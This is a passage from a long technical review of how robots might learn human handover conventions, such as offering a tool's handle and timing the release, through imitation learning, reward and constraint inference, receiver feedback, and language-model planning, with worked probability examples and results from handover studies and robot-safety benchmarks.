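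By this reasoning, the conventions from the kitchen example should differ in how easily a robot learns them:

| Convention | Why it should transfer | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop within comfortable reach | Every handover shows a meeting point | The robot's arm has a different reach |
| Wait until the receiver is ready | A glance or an open hand comes before the reach | Action leakage |
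| Offer the handle | The pattern recurs across many tools | Careless givers, or few dangerous objects in the data |
| Let go once the receiver has a firm grip | It happens in every handover | Video does not record grip force |
| Put the object down if the receiver's hands are full | Cameras can see the full hands | Few recordings include the situation |

Supporters also expect robots to apply conventions learned with some objects to others. A robot that has seen people offer the handles of screwdrivers, hammers and pans might do the same with a bread knife. The lack of knives in the data matters less if the robot has learned the general rule "offer the handle", whereas learning a separate habit for each tool would leave gaps even with a very large dataset.

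### Copying people's faults

The obvious objection is that a cloned policy reproduces its demonstrators' lapses. People get tired, hurry, and pass scissors blade first to someone they know well, and more data of the same quality would not train the robot to do this less often.

Robots can learn conventions from imperfect demonstrations partly because people tend to share conventions but make different mistakes. The good poses in Cakmak and colleagues' experiment clustered around a few values, even though ten people had set them independently. A robot that always chose the most common behaviour would drop a fault that appears in one handover out of ten, but keep any fault that most people share.

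Developers can also filter the data. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, understands that only a fraction of teleoperated recordings are useful for training. Xiaomi (2026) pretrained a model on 100,000 hours of recordings made without a robot, then continued training on a smaller collection that included filtered robot data and high-quality recordings made without one. Filtering for safety would need to be very thorough. If 100 out of 1,000 knife handovers are blade first and a filter removes 90 of those, 10 of the remaining 910 are still blade first. A robot that reproduced this rate while passing one knife a day would offer the blade about four times a year.

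Filtering out the blade-first handovers also requires someone to decide that they are wrong, which more or less means writing the rule. The same is true of hiring better demonstrators and telling them always to offer the handle. Better recording equipment doesn't require a rule, but it solves a different problem. Generalist argues that teleoperation makes people slow and stilted, and gives its demonstrators handheld devices that let them feel the forces and react naturally. These devices capture people's reflexes more faithfully, including the careless ones.

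Robots can improve on their demonstrators through practice. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used models pretrained on human video to propose and rank corrections when a robot failed, which raised its success rate on seven tasks from 40% to 81%. But their system ranks a situation by how close it seems to completing the task, so a knife delivered blade first would still count as delivered.

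Preference feedback fits the original argument better, because people can often recognise a bad handover without being able to say what is wrong with it. Cakmak and colleagues' participants did this when they labelled poses, as did the people who tuned Kim and colleagues' robot. But someone has to experience, or at least see, a bad handover before rejecting it. That is acceptable when a gripper holds on a little too long, but people would have to compare knife handovers on a screen or with a harmless replica.

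## The view that robots should infer the reasons behind what people do

A cloned policy can learn that people offer the handle without learning why they do it. Some researchers want robots to infer people's reasons from their behaviour and plan movements that satisfy those reasons.

The case for inferring reasons is strongest when the robot has no relevant demonstration to copy. Suppose someone asks for a soldering iron, which appears in none of the robot's recordings. If the robot has inferred from other handovers that receivers must be able to use what they are given, and that people keep sharp or hot parts away from each other, it can offer the handle and turn the hot tip aside. If the receiver's right hand is in a cast, the robot can offer the iron to the left hand or put it in its stand.

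Knowing the reason for a habit also shows when the habit is pointless. People hold a knife by the blunt back of the blade partly to avoid cutting themselves. A steel gripper has no skin to cut, so a robot could hold the blade in whatever way leaves the most handle free.

### Reward inference

Reward inference means working out from behaviour what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. The robot represents the goal as a reward function, which scores every way of doing the task, and looks for the function that best explains the demonstrations. This is difficult because many functions fit the same demonstrations. For example, Scobee and Sastry (2019) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any behaviour is optimal if the reward is always zero.

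Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed one of the most studied solutions. They were modelling drivers' choice of routes from noisy, imperfect data, so they assumed that people usually choose well but sometimes don't. In their model, the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ (a whole sequence of situations and actions) is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

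$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{e^{R_w(\xi)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad R_w(\xi) = w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ is a list of features, such as how much of the handle is free and how close the blade comes to the receiver. The weights $w$ express how much each feature matters, and $Z(w)$ is the sum of $e^{R_w}$ over every possible trajectory, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose someone passing a knife can offer it handle first (reward 3), lay it on the counter (reward 2) or offer it blade first (reward 1). The exponentials of these rewards are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, so the model predicts the choices 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Each choice is about 2.7 times as likely as one with a reward one unit lower.

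To learn the weights, the robot does this calculation in reverse. It guesses the weights, predicts how often each feature should occur, and compares the prediction with the demonstrations. If the handle is free in 90% of demonstrations but the robot predicted 60%, it raises the weight on a free handle. It repeats this until the predicted and demonstrated averages match. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the method is called "maximum entropy" because the model matches the demonstrators' average features and is otherwise as random as possible.

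Inferring the reasons behind people's actions can help a robot avoid copying their faults. If nine givers in ten offer the handle and one offers the blade, the best-fitting difference in reward between the two is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. The robot can then choose the higher-reward movement every time and treat the tenth giver's behaviour as a slip, whereas a cloned policy would reproduce the mixture.

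However, a reward allows trade-offs between safety and convenience. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two routes to a goal, and the same reasoning applies to handing over a knife. Suppose a blade-first handover scores 10 because it is quick, and a handle-first one scores 9 because the giver has to turn the knife around. Demonstrators always choose the handle. Either a penalty of 1.5 for offering the blade, which reduces that score to 8.5, or an outright prohibition would explain their choice. In a cramped kitchen, where turning the knife is harder, the handle-first handover might score only 8. A robot that had learned the penalty would then offer the blade, while one that had learned the prohibition would still turn the knife around.

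### Constraint inference

Constraint inference means working out from behaviour what the demonstrator was avoiding. The basic idea is to look for things that an unconstrained person would often do and that demonstrators never do. Scobee and Sastry turned this into a procedure:

1. Start with a list of possible constraints and a nominal reward, which describes the task without them.
2. Use the maximum-entropy model to predict how often an unconstrained person would break each one.
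3. Discard any constraint that a demonstrator broke.
4. Of those left, adopt the constraint that rules out the largest share of the predicted behaviour.
5. Update the predictions and repeat, until another constraint would hardly improve the match with the demonstrations.

The fourth step follows from the formula for $P(\xi)$. A constraint removes some trajectories from the sum $Z$, which makes all the remaining ones more probable. If it removes a share $p$ of the predicted behaviour and none of the $N$ demonstrations, then

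$$\frac{P(\text{demonstrations} \mid \text{constraint})}{P(\text{demonstrations} \mid \text{no constraint})} = \frac{1}{(1-p)^N}$$

Suppose a giver following no constraint would point the blade at the receiver in 40% of handovers. The probability of ten demonstrations without this hazard would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Those demonstrations are 165 times as probable if givers are following a constraint, so they are strong evidence of one. But if the hazard would arise in only 1% of handovers, ten demonstrations without it have a probability of 90% even with no constraint, and provide almost no evidence of one. The robot would need about 300 such demonstrations to bring that probability below 5%.

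| How often an unconstrained giver would create the hazard | Probability of ten clean demonstrations | Clean demonstrations needed to bring this below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6% | 6 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

The probability that a constraint exists depends both on these figures and on how plausible the constraint was to begin with. If the robot starts with even odds, ten clean demonstrations raise the probability of a constraint to 99.4% in the 40% case but only to 52.5% in the 1% case. The calculation also assumes that the demonstrations are independent, but ten handovers by one careful person are weaker evidence than ten by different people.

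Scobee and Sastry's own tests show the same pattern. In a simulated grid, where the task was to travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, their method recovered most of the constraints from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly anyone heading for that goal would make such a move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a loose stopping rule, it produced many false constraints.

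They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The nominal reward came from recordings of people crossing the same space when it was empty. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle but also marked three patches of clear floor as forbidden.

In the third step of the procedure, a single blade-first handover among a thousand is enough to eliminate the rule against pointing blades, although it would hardly change an inferred reward. Researchers therefore have to filter out careless demonstrations first, just as they would for imitation learning. Liu and colleagues describe a softer constraint that limits average behaviour and allows occasional breaches. Such a constraint could remain in place despite a careless demonstration, but it would also permit the robot to hand over the blade first occasionally.

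### When several reasons fit the same behaviour

Offering the handle is both convenient and safe, so even a large set of perfect demonstrations may not reveal which reason the givers had. The two reasons call for different behaviour only in some situations:

| Situation | "Make the tool easy to use" | "Never point a blade at anyone" |
|---|---|---|
| Knife, for chopping | Offer the handle | Offer the handle |
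| Wooden spoon, for stirring | Offer the handle | No preference |
| Knife, to go straight into the sink | Little preference | Keep the blade away from the receiver |
| Knife for chopping, with a child standing nearby | Offer the handle | Keep the blade away from the child as well |

A thousand recordings of the first situation would not help a robot choose between the two reasons, because both predict those recordings equally well, but a few recordings of the third would help a lot. Suppose that when the knife is going into the sink, a giver who cares only about ease of use offers the handle half the time, while one who cares about blades does so 95% of the time. Each handle-first handover makes the second reason 1.9 times as likely relative to the first, and five of them make it about 25 times as likely. Handovers of screwdrivers and keys can help too, since the receiver's grip matters more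 than the danger with these objects.

The robot can infer more than one reason for an action, because a reward function can include both ease of use and safety. But the robot needs to know how much weight to give each when they conflict, and those weights remain uncertain until then.

Liu and colleagues describe constraint inference as an ill-posed problem because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. A common remedy is to prefer the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the behaviour. This avoids banning everything the demonstrators happened not to do, but the smallest set may also protect the fewest people. If the recordings show only adults passing kitchen knives, a rule covering only kitchen knives and adults is enough to explain them. Liu and colleagues also review a method that treats everything outside the range of the demonstrations as unsafe.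 This is more cautious, but the robot loses most of its ability to handle new situations, which was the main attraction of inferring reasons.

### Learning from the receiver

A robot can also gather evidence by handing things over and observing how people respond. Bestick, Pandya and colleagues, in *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, used this approach to learn which arm positions a person finds comfortable. They represented discomfort as a cost $C$ that grows as the arm's joints move away from a neutral posture, with a separate weight for each joint. The robot's grip and the position of the object leave the receiver a set $Q$ of possible arm positions, and the receiver chooses position $q$ with probability

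$$P(q \mid Q) = \frac{e^{-C(q)}}{\sum_{q' \in Q} e^{-C(q')}}$$

This is the maximum-entropy model again, with cost in place of reward. The sum covers only the positions that were possible, which prevents the common mistake of treating a forced choice as a preference. If two grips have costs of 1 and 3, the receiver should choose the first 88% of the time. If the robot's gripper is covering the first, the receiver has to choose the second, so that choice isn't evidence about comfort. A robot that only counted grips would conclude that people prefer the more awkward grip.

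Bestick and colleagues compared an active robot, which offered objects in whatever way it expected to learn most from, with a passive one, which always made the offer it believed would be most comfortable. Five people took bicycle handlebars and a bicycle lock from the robot. The active robot always offered the handlebars, whose two widely separated grips made people's choices more informative, and the passive robot always offered the lock. The active robot predicted people's later choices better after one or two handovers, but the passive one soon caught up, and four of the five participants preferred it. Everyone tried the active version first, so getting used to the robot may have influenced this preference.

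The study shows that a robot can learn what a person finds comfortable from a few ordinary handovers. Learning about danger this way would be harder. With a knife, a robot using the active strategy might well offer the blade, because the receiver's reaction would be very informative.

In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016) asked people directly how well a robot handed them a 1.5-litre water bottle. The people's hands approached at between 0.1 and 1 metre per second. After each handover, the person either rated it from 1 to 10 or said whether it was better than another. The researchers assumed that these answers reflected a hidden reward, which they estimated with a statistical model that allowed for inconsistent ratings. The robot then adjusted seven settings, including the stiffness of its arm and how readily its fingers opened.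 After the first 40 handovers, it updated the settings every ten handovers. To save people's time, it used the estimated reward to score 500 imagined handovers before each update.

The estimated reward rose from 6.8 to about 8, averaged over five repetitions of the whole process. The ratings also showed preferences that would have been hard to write down in advance. When the receiver stood still, people liked the fingers to open quickly and smoothly, with the exchange over in 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. When the receiver was moving, they preferred a more yielding arm and a firmer grip. The initial settings kept the fingers closed until the person supported half of the bottle's weight, and learning raised that share to about 80%.

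The improvement is less certain than it sounds, because the researchers measured it with the same reward model that guided the learning. They also acknowledge testing only one object and a few people. The inferred reward predicts which settings people will rate highly for a bottle, but it does not include a reason that would also apply to a pan of hot soup.

### Clues in the room

People's preferences also leave traces in their surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot whose owner, Alice, sends it across a room without mentioning the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time without breaking the vase. If she did not care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot infers that it should go around the vase. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020)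 applies the same reasoning to a carpet without footprints beside a paved path.

The method considers every sequence of actions that could have led to the present state of the room and finds the reward that would make that state likely. In simple simulated rooms, it distinguished between side effects that Alice would and would not want. When a toy train needed a battery, the robot supplied one, because a battery was already missing and the train was running. Two other methods, which penalised any change to the room, failed to keep the train running when nobody had asked them to.

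When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the robot walked straight into it, because finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it. As in the 1% case, people's behaviour gives little evidence about hazards they would hardly ever have created. Shah and colleagues found that the robot did avoid the vase when it was unsure where Alice had started, because some of her possible routes then passed through the vase.

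In a real kitchen, such clues might help a robot distinguish between reasons that it can't tell apart from handovers alone. Knives in a block with their handles out are both easy and safe to grab. But if the block is on a high shelf, the owner has made the knives harder to reach, which suggests a concern about safety, perhaps because of a child.

Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic, because they specified the relevant features by hand and told the robot exactly how its actions would change the room. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced both with learned models. Their method could reproduce a skill with a simulated body after seeing a single state sampled from a policy that had mastered it. This is a considerable advance, but a kitchen contains many more objects, and many more sequences of events could have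 led to its current state.

### What the robot must know beforehand

The main objection to inferring reasons is that the robot needs a good deal of knowledge before it can start. It needs a baseline, meaning a prediction of what people would do without the constraint. The 40% in the knife example is an assumption, and no number of clean demonstrations can confirm it. Ten clean demonstrations are strong evidence of a constraint if that figure is right, but if the true figure is 10%, they would be fairly unremarkable even without one.

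Scobee and Sastry could measure their baseline by removing the obstacle. Researchers cannot remove people's concern about blades, but they could film people passing harmless objects of the same shape, such as toy knives. People would probably still turn some of the toys around out of habit, so the measured baseline would be too low and the robot would need more demonstrations than necessary. A baseline that is too low is safer than one that is too high, provided the robot stays cautious in the meantime.

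The robot also needs the right features. Without a measure of sharpness, it cannot infer a rule about sharp objects and may instead infer one about a property that usually goes with sharpness, such as shininess. It would then take care with a steel ladle but not with a ceramic knife. In newer methods, a neural network learns the constraint from the robot's measurements. This reduces the need to choose features by hand, but a more flexible model can also fit more wrong explanations.

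Most constraint inference also assumes that the reward is known. Liu and colleagues explain that otherwise, infinitely many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour. Comparing several tasks can help narrow the possibilities. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a method that searches for one constraint shared by several tasks, each with its own known reward. Chopping, stirring and tightening a screw call for different movements, so something people avoid in all three is unlikely to be a side effect of one task. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* extends the idea to people with different aims by separating the constraints they share from their individual preferences.

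Another objection is that learning a constraint can involve breaking it. In many methods, the robot acts on its current guess about the constraints, compares the result with the demonstrations and adds constraints where the two differ. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by having the robot predict violations instead of committing them. The robot first learns from safe demonstrations how actions change the situation. It then makes small random changes to a demonstrator's actions, predicts the outcome and keeps the versions that would have earned a higher reward. If the demonstrator was acting optimally, these versions must break a constraint, or the demonstrator would have chosen them.

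On five simulated control tasks, the method reduced violations by between 34.6% and 96.8% compared with an earlier method that also learned from data that could include violations. This largely answers the objection about unsafe data, at least in simulation. Some violations remained, however, and a simulated four-legged robot still spent about 15 of every 1,000 steps in a forbidden area, down from 82. The method also detects a forbidden action only if that action would have earned a higher reward than what the demonstrator did. It can therefore detect that offering the blade is forbidden if doing so saves time, but it misses dangerous careless movements that gain nothing.

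Finally, a constraint inferred from people may not suit a robot's body. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) showed that constraint inference recovers the situations in which failure has become inevitable, including those where it has not yet happened. Those situations depend on how the demonstrator can move. Suppose a knife is moving towards someone at 0.5 metres per second. A person who can decelerate it at 5 metres per second squared needs 2.5 centimetres to stop, but a robot arm that can manage only 1 metre per second squared needs 12.5 centimetres. If the robot copies the distance that was safe for people, it will stop too late. Working out a safe distance for the robot requires knowing how quickly it can brake and that people were trying to avoid injury rather than keep a particular distance.

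## The view that language models already know the conventions

Supporters of this view argue that a language model has already learned the conventions from its training text, so a robot can query it. People rarely explain how to pass a knife while they are passing one, but they have explained it many times in writing. Cookery courses, workshop manuals and guides for parents include the advice, and people have also described the accidents that follow when someone ignores it.

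Unlike most recordings of handovers, text covers accidents, which nobody would stage for a demonstration, and often gives the reason for a convention, which a robot may be unable to infer from behaviour alone. Even if no soldering iron appears in the robot's recordings, a language model can identify the hot tip and explain why it should point away from the receiver. Engineers can read the explanation before the robot moves.

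### From a request to a grasp

A language model produces words, so the robot needs other software to turn them into a movement. Tulbure, Zurbrügg and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Handover*, built a system that starts from an image with depth measurements and a sentence naming the tool and what the person will do with it. It then works in five steps:

1. A language model describes how the person will use the tool, lists its parts, and chooses one part for the person's hand and one for the robot's gripper.
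2. A vision model finds the parts in the image, and the language model uses the object's geometry to correct missing or contradictory labels.
3. A grasp planner proposes ways to hold the object, based only on its shape.
4. The language model picks the grasp that best leaves the person's part free.
5. The robot turns the object so that the person's part points towards them.

When the system hands someone a screwdriver to use on a screw, it grips the shaft so that the person can take the handle. Nobody wrote a rule about screwdrivers or trained it on handovers.

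Most of the benefit comes from knowing which part the person needs. In tests on 60 household objects, the grasp planner alone chose a grasp that left this part free 49% of the time. When the language model named the part and a fixed rule kept the gripper away from it, the figure rose to 74%. Letting the language model choose the grasp as well added only five percentage points. When people labelled the correct parts by hand and a suitable grasp was always available, the language model chose well 98% of the time, so most of the errors came from the earlier steps.

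The researchers used two OpenAI models from 2024, which were better at predicting where a person would hold an object than at deciding where the robot should. For everyday objects with less obvious parts, GPT-4o got the person's part right 95% of the time but the robot's part only 62%. For example, it chose the middle of a stapler's base for the robot, which would get in the way of the person using it. The gap may reflect what people write about, since instructions for using a stapler are much more common than instructions for passing one. But o1-preview, which reasons at greater length before answering, got the robot's part right 87% of the time, so a model can work out some conventions that people don't write down.

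### The screwdriver and the upside-down mug

Fourteen people then compared the system with GraspGPT, an earlier method that also uses a language model but does not account for what the receiver will do next. Each person took an object from the robot and immediately used it, for seven combinations of object and task. Overall, 12 of the 14 preferred the new system. The result was clearest for the screwdriver, where 88% preferred the new system. Nobody using it had to change their grip before driving the screw, while 36% of people using GraspGPT did.

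The robot did less well with the mug, which it offered with the handle towards the receiver but upside down. Most people (57%) still preferred this to GraspGPT's version, but slightly fewer thought that the robot had understood the task, and two people had to adjust their grip instead of one. The robot had followed the convention about handles but broken the one about keeping a cup upright, which would matter much more if the mug were full.

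The mistake comes from the fifth step, which points the handle at the receiver but lets the robot rotate the mug around the line between them. This rotation hardly matters for a screwdriver, whose handle is much the same all the way round, but turning a mug halfway spills its contents. The planner in Cakmak and colleagues' 2011 experiment made the same mistake, and examples posed by ten people were enough to avoid it.

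Any current language model could explain that a mug should stay upright, but Tulbure and colleagues designed their system to query the model only about parts and grasps. The model's knowledge of a convention is useful only if the system queries it and can act on the answer. Engineers can add a question about orientation, and the researchers plan to include orientation constraints, but somebody still has to think of the convention first, as with written rules. A more open question, such as "what could go wrong with this handover?", would rely less on engineers' foresight, provided the system could turn any answer into a movement.

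### Picturing the receiver's hand

People may hold the same tool in several ways, such as gripping a hammer near the end of the handle for force or nearer the head for precision. To account for this, GENESIS-Handover, which Scheidemann and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a language model to describe several ways of holding the object for the task. An image generator then produces a picture of each, based on a photograph of the real object, and other software estimates the three-dimensional position of the hand and object in each picture.

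When the receiver reaches out, the robot compares their hand with the hands in the pictures. For picture $i$, it calculates

$$D^{(i)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\lVert J_k^{\text{live}} - J_k^{(i)} \right\rVert^2$$

where $J_k^{\text{live}}$ is the position of joint $k$ in the real hand, measured from the wrist, and $J_k^{(i)}$ is the same joint's position in the picture. The robot chooses the picture with the smallest total. It then moves the object to the same position relative to the real hand, and keeps adjusting as the hand moves.

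The pictures were fairly realistic. For 12 objects, the typical generated grip was within 15 millimetres of one that a real person had used, and for the knife the difference was about 9 millimetres. In a larger set of 140 grips, 11% were infeasible, mostly because the software had misaligned the real object with the one in the picture.

Twelve people tried the system on a four-legged robot with an arm, using a mug, a ladle, a screwdriver, a hammer and a paintbrush. They also tried AFT-Handover, an earlier method from the same laboratory that turns the object according to a general prediction of where people hold it. Each method made 60 handovers, and the researchers rated videos of them without knowing which method the robot was using:

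| Adjustment needed before using the object | GENESIS-Handover | AFT-Handover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6 |
| Small | 30 | 28 |
| Large | 11 | 21 |
| Handover failed | 3 | 5 |

Ten of the 12 participants thought GENESIS-Handover understood the task better, and eight preferred it overall. But participants still had to adjust their grip or the object in most handovers, and ratings of safety and comfort did not differ significantly. The robot again presented the mug upside down. Neither user study included a knife or anything hot, so both provide evidence about convenience but only indirectly about safety.

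### Robot constitutions

Language models can also help write general rules. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use them to produce robot constitutions, which are lists of principles for a model to follow when it decides what a robot may do. The aim is semantic safety, which depends on what objects and situations mean as well as on distances and forces. For example, a collision limit applies equally to a cup of water and a cup of bleach, but a robot should not hand the bleach to a child.

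The process starts with images of real scenes and reports of injuries treated in hospitals. Models use these to describe possible dangerous situations and write rules that would prevent them, then merge the rules into constitutions of different lengths. A further step, auto-amending, searches for cases that a rule handles badly and makes its wording more precise. For example, "never hand anyone a sharp object" would prevent a robot from helping a cook who needs a knife. An amendment could permit the handover if an adult has asked for the knife and the handle is facing them.

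To score a constitution, the researchers give it to a model with a situation and a proposed action, then compare the model's verdict with people's judgements. The best generated constitution agreed with people 84.3% of the time, more often than constitutions written by people or a model with no constitution. Generating constitutions partly answers the objection that nobody can foresee every hazard, because the process can draw on far more cases than an engineer could read. The accompanying ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of semantic safety tests, covers about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions.

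### What the ASIMOV tests measure

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, with three parts. In one, the model receives a written description of a situation, such as a three-year-old with a grandmother's pill in his mouth, and must identify the likely injury and whether a given action would help. In another, it receives a generated video and must identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury. In the third, it receives an image and a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load, and must point to objects the robot can safely handle.

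In September 2025, the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average when given text. They were worse at judging actions, where the best scored 74%, and GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks fell by 40 percentage points with video. Performance was worst on the robot's physical limits, which the models tested violated in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Many errors concerned the gripper. A model may identify that a person needs the handle of a hammer but fail to predict that the hammer will swing round in a simple clamp, a kind of gripper rarely discussed in text written by and for people with hands.

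Supporters can reply that a little training corrects this. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 further examples that listed the objects in an image and checked each one against the stated limit. It then violated fewer limits than any of the leading models.

Newer models have improved greatly. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google released in July 2026, plans a robot's actions and leaves the movements to a VLA. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report large gains on two safety tests, one of following physical constraints and one of detecting people nearby. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, gives the scores:

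| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting a person within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Two general-purpose models did far better than a robotics model released only a few months earlier, which supports the claim that broad training supplies much of the necessary knowledge. But a protective stop that missed a nearby person 7% of the time would be unacceptable, and Google DeepMind tells users in its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work.

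The newest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests what a model does when it is in charge of a robot. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities: refusing tasks that break operating limits, stopping the robot in an emergency, not giving the VLA tasks it is unlikely to complete, and asking a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear. Asking for help would be useful if, for example, someone in a kitchen asked for the scissors while an adult and a child were both holding out a hand.

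### Forces and timing

The most common objection is that text omits forces and timing. People write "make sure they have hold of it before you let go", but they don't write how much of the weight the receiver should be supporting by then. Kupcsik and colleagues needed ratings of real handovers to find the share people preferred for a water bottle, which they could not have learned from text.

Some participants' complaints about GENESIS-Handover seem to confirm this, since 76% were unsure when the robot would let go. But the system had no explicit method for deciding when to release the object, so the study did not test whether a language model could have helped.

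Speed is a problem too. Tulbure and colleagues' system took between 3 and 25 seconds to choose a grasp, which is acceptable before the robot picks up a screwdriver but not once the receiver has touched it. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is much faster, but its estimates of when something happens in a video are off by 0.96 seconds on average. In Kupcsik and colleagues' study, people standing still preferred the whole physical exchange to take less time than that.

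Supporters reply that the language model only has to do part of the task. It can choose which end of an object to offer, while a force sensor and a conventional controller handle the release. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others help to cover.

This works well when the decisions are separate, as with choosing the handle and limiting the arm's speed. Letting go is harder to divide up because the right force depends on what the object is. A robot should wait for the receiver to take a firmer grip on a bowl of hot soup than on a wooden spoon, although the two may weigh the same. The language model could recognise the soup and send the controller a command to release it more cautiously, but engineers would still need measurements to decide how much more cautiously.

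### Right answers and wrong movements

A robot can also know the convention and fail to carry it out. Utomo reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 scored 74% on a task-completion test when it directed a person operating a robot remotely, but only 60% when it directed a vision-language-action model on a real robot. The person could presumably make up for unclear instructions or recover from a poor grasp.

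The gap is larger when a model controls the arm and a person is nearby. *LEASH* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon had to hand a small knife to a person or move a cleaver around someone's hand. On a physical robot, none of them completed either task safely, though all four could have said which end of the knife to offer. The models were more cautious in physical scenes with people than in simulation, so the failures may include refusals as well as dangerous movements.

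Supporters can point to rapid progress. Anthropic found that a general-purpose chat model with no robotics training can sometimes pick a plate off a counter and set it on a stove. On the company's tests of robot control, its Claude Opus 4 scored 0.115 and its later Mythos Preview scored 0.389. Reliability is still poor but is improving with each generation.

They can also avoid the problem by leaving the movement to an ordinary motion planner. Tulbure and colleagues did this in 75 handovers on a real robot, and 83% succeeded. Among the 30 with simple objects and familiar tasks, including five with a knife, the rate was 93%. They counted a handover as successful if the person received the object in a usable way, but they did not report how close the blade came to anyone's hand.

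## Do people's handovers show which end to offer?

People usually offer the handle of a tool when the receiver is about to use it, but they often hold the handle themselves when the receiver only has to put the tool down. A robot that copies people will therefore learn to offer different ends depending on what the receivers in its recordings were about to do.

### A key and a screwdriver

The most detailed evidence comes from *On the choice of grasp type and location when handing over* (Cini, Ortenzi and colleagues, 2019). The researchers asked 17 pairs of people to pass each other 17 objects, including a key, a screwdriver, two pens, several bottles and glasses, and a toy monkey. The giver first did two tasks with each object alone, then handed it to a partner who did the same two tasks. One task was always to put the object on a box. The other depended on the object, and for the key and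 the screwdriver it required holding the handle. Everyone repeated each task three times, and the researchers went through the video frame by frame and labelled 5,202 grasps.

| Situation | Held the key by its handle | Held the screwdriver by its handle |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, putting it on the box | 45.1% | 100% |
| Alone, using it | 100% | 100% |
| Giving it to someone who will put it on the box | 84.3% | 60.8% |
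| Giving it to someone who will use it | 5.9% | 21.6% |

A robot trained on recordings of people tidying up could learn to keep the handle and offer the other end. Adding recordings of people using tools would help only if the robot could tell the two situations apart. With equal numbers of each, a cloned policy that could not tell what the receiver was about to do would hold the screwdriver by its handle and offer the tip 41% of the time, even to someone standing in front of a loose screw.

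The experiment also helps to separate the reasons for offering the handle, because a screwdriver's tip is equally sharp whatever the receiver does next. Givers offered the screwdriver's handle in 20 of 51 handovers when the receiver would put it down, and in 40 of 51 when the receiver would use it. In the maximum-entropy model, the difference in reward between two choices is the natural logarithm of the ratio in which people make them, so the reward for offering the handle rather than the tip rises from −0.4 to 1.3. For the key, it rises from −1.7 to 2.8. The receiver's need for the handle accounts for the whole increase. Without that need, the reward is negative for both objects, so any worry about the tip mattered less to most givers than their own convenience.

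Some givers may still have been cautious with the screwdriver. All of them held it by the handle when they put it on the box themselves, but 39% left the handle free when passing it to someone else for the same purpose. With the key, which is harmless, people held the handle more often when passing it than when placing it themselves. Caution would explain the contrast, but so would a habit people have formed with screwdrivers and not with keys.

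The experiment may exaggerate how considerate people are, because Cini and colleagues did not allow receivers to shift the object in their hand or use the other hand. In an ordinary kitchen, the receiver can quickly turn a badly presented spoon around, so the giver has less reason to take care.

Receivers benefit when a robot follows the convention. In *The Grasp Strategy of a Robot Passer Influences Performance and Quality*, Ortenzi, Cini and colleagues (2020) had 22 people take a drill, a mug, a mustard bottle, scissors and a screwdriver from a robot and use each one immediately. In half of the 660 trials, the robot used the grasp that a standard planner rated most stable. In the other half, it used a grasp that the researchers had chosen to leave the handle free. With the handle free, people reached for the object no faster, but they finished the task sooner, adjusted their grip less often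 and clearly preferred the handover. The planner did not follow the convention, and more than 73% of the grasps it proposed covered at least part of the area the person needed (more than 66% for the bottle). The scissors were 3D-printed, so this experiment too measured convenience rather than protection from a blade.

### Telling good examples from bad

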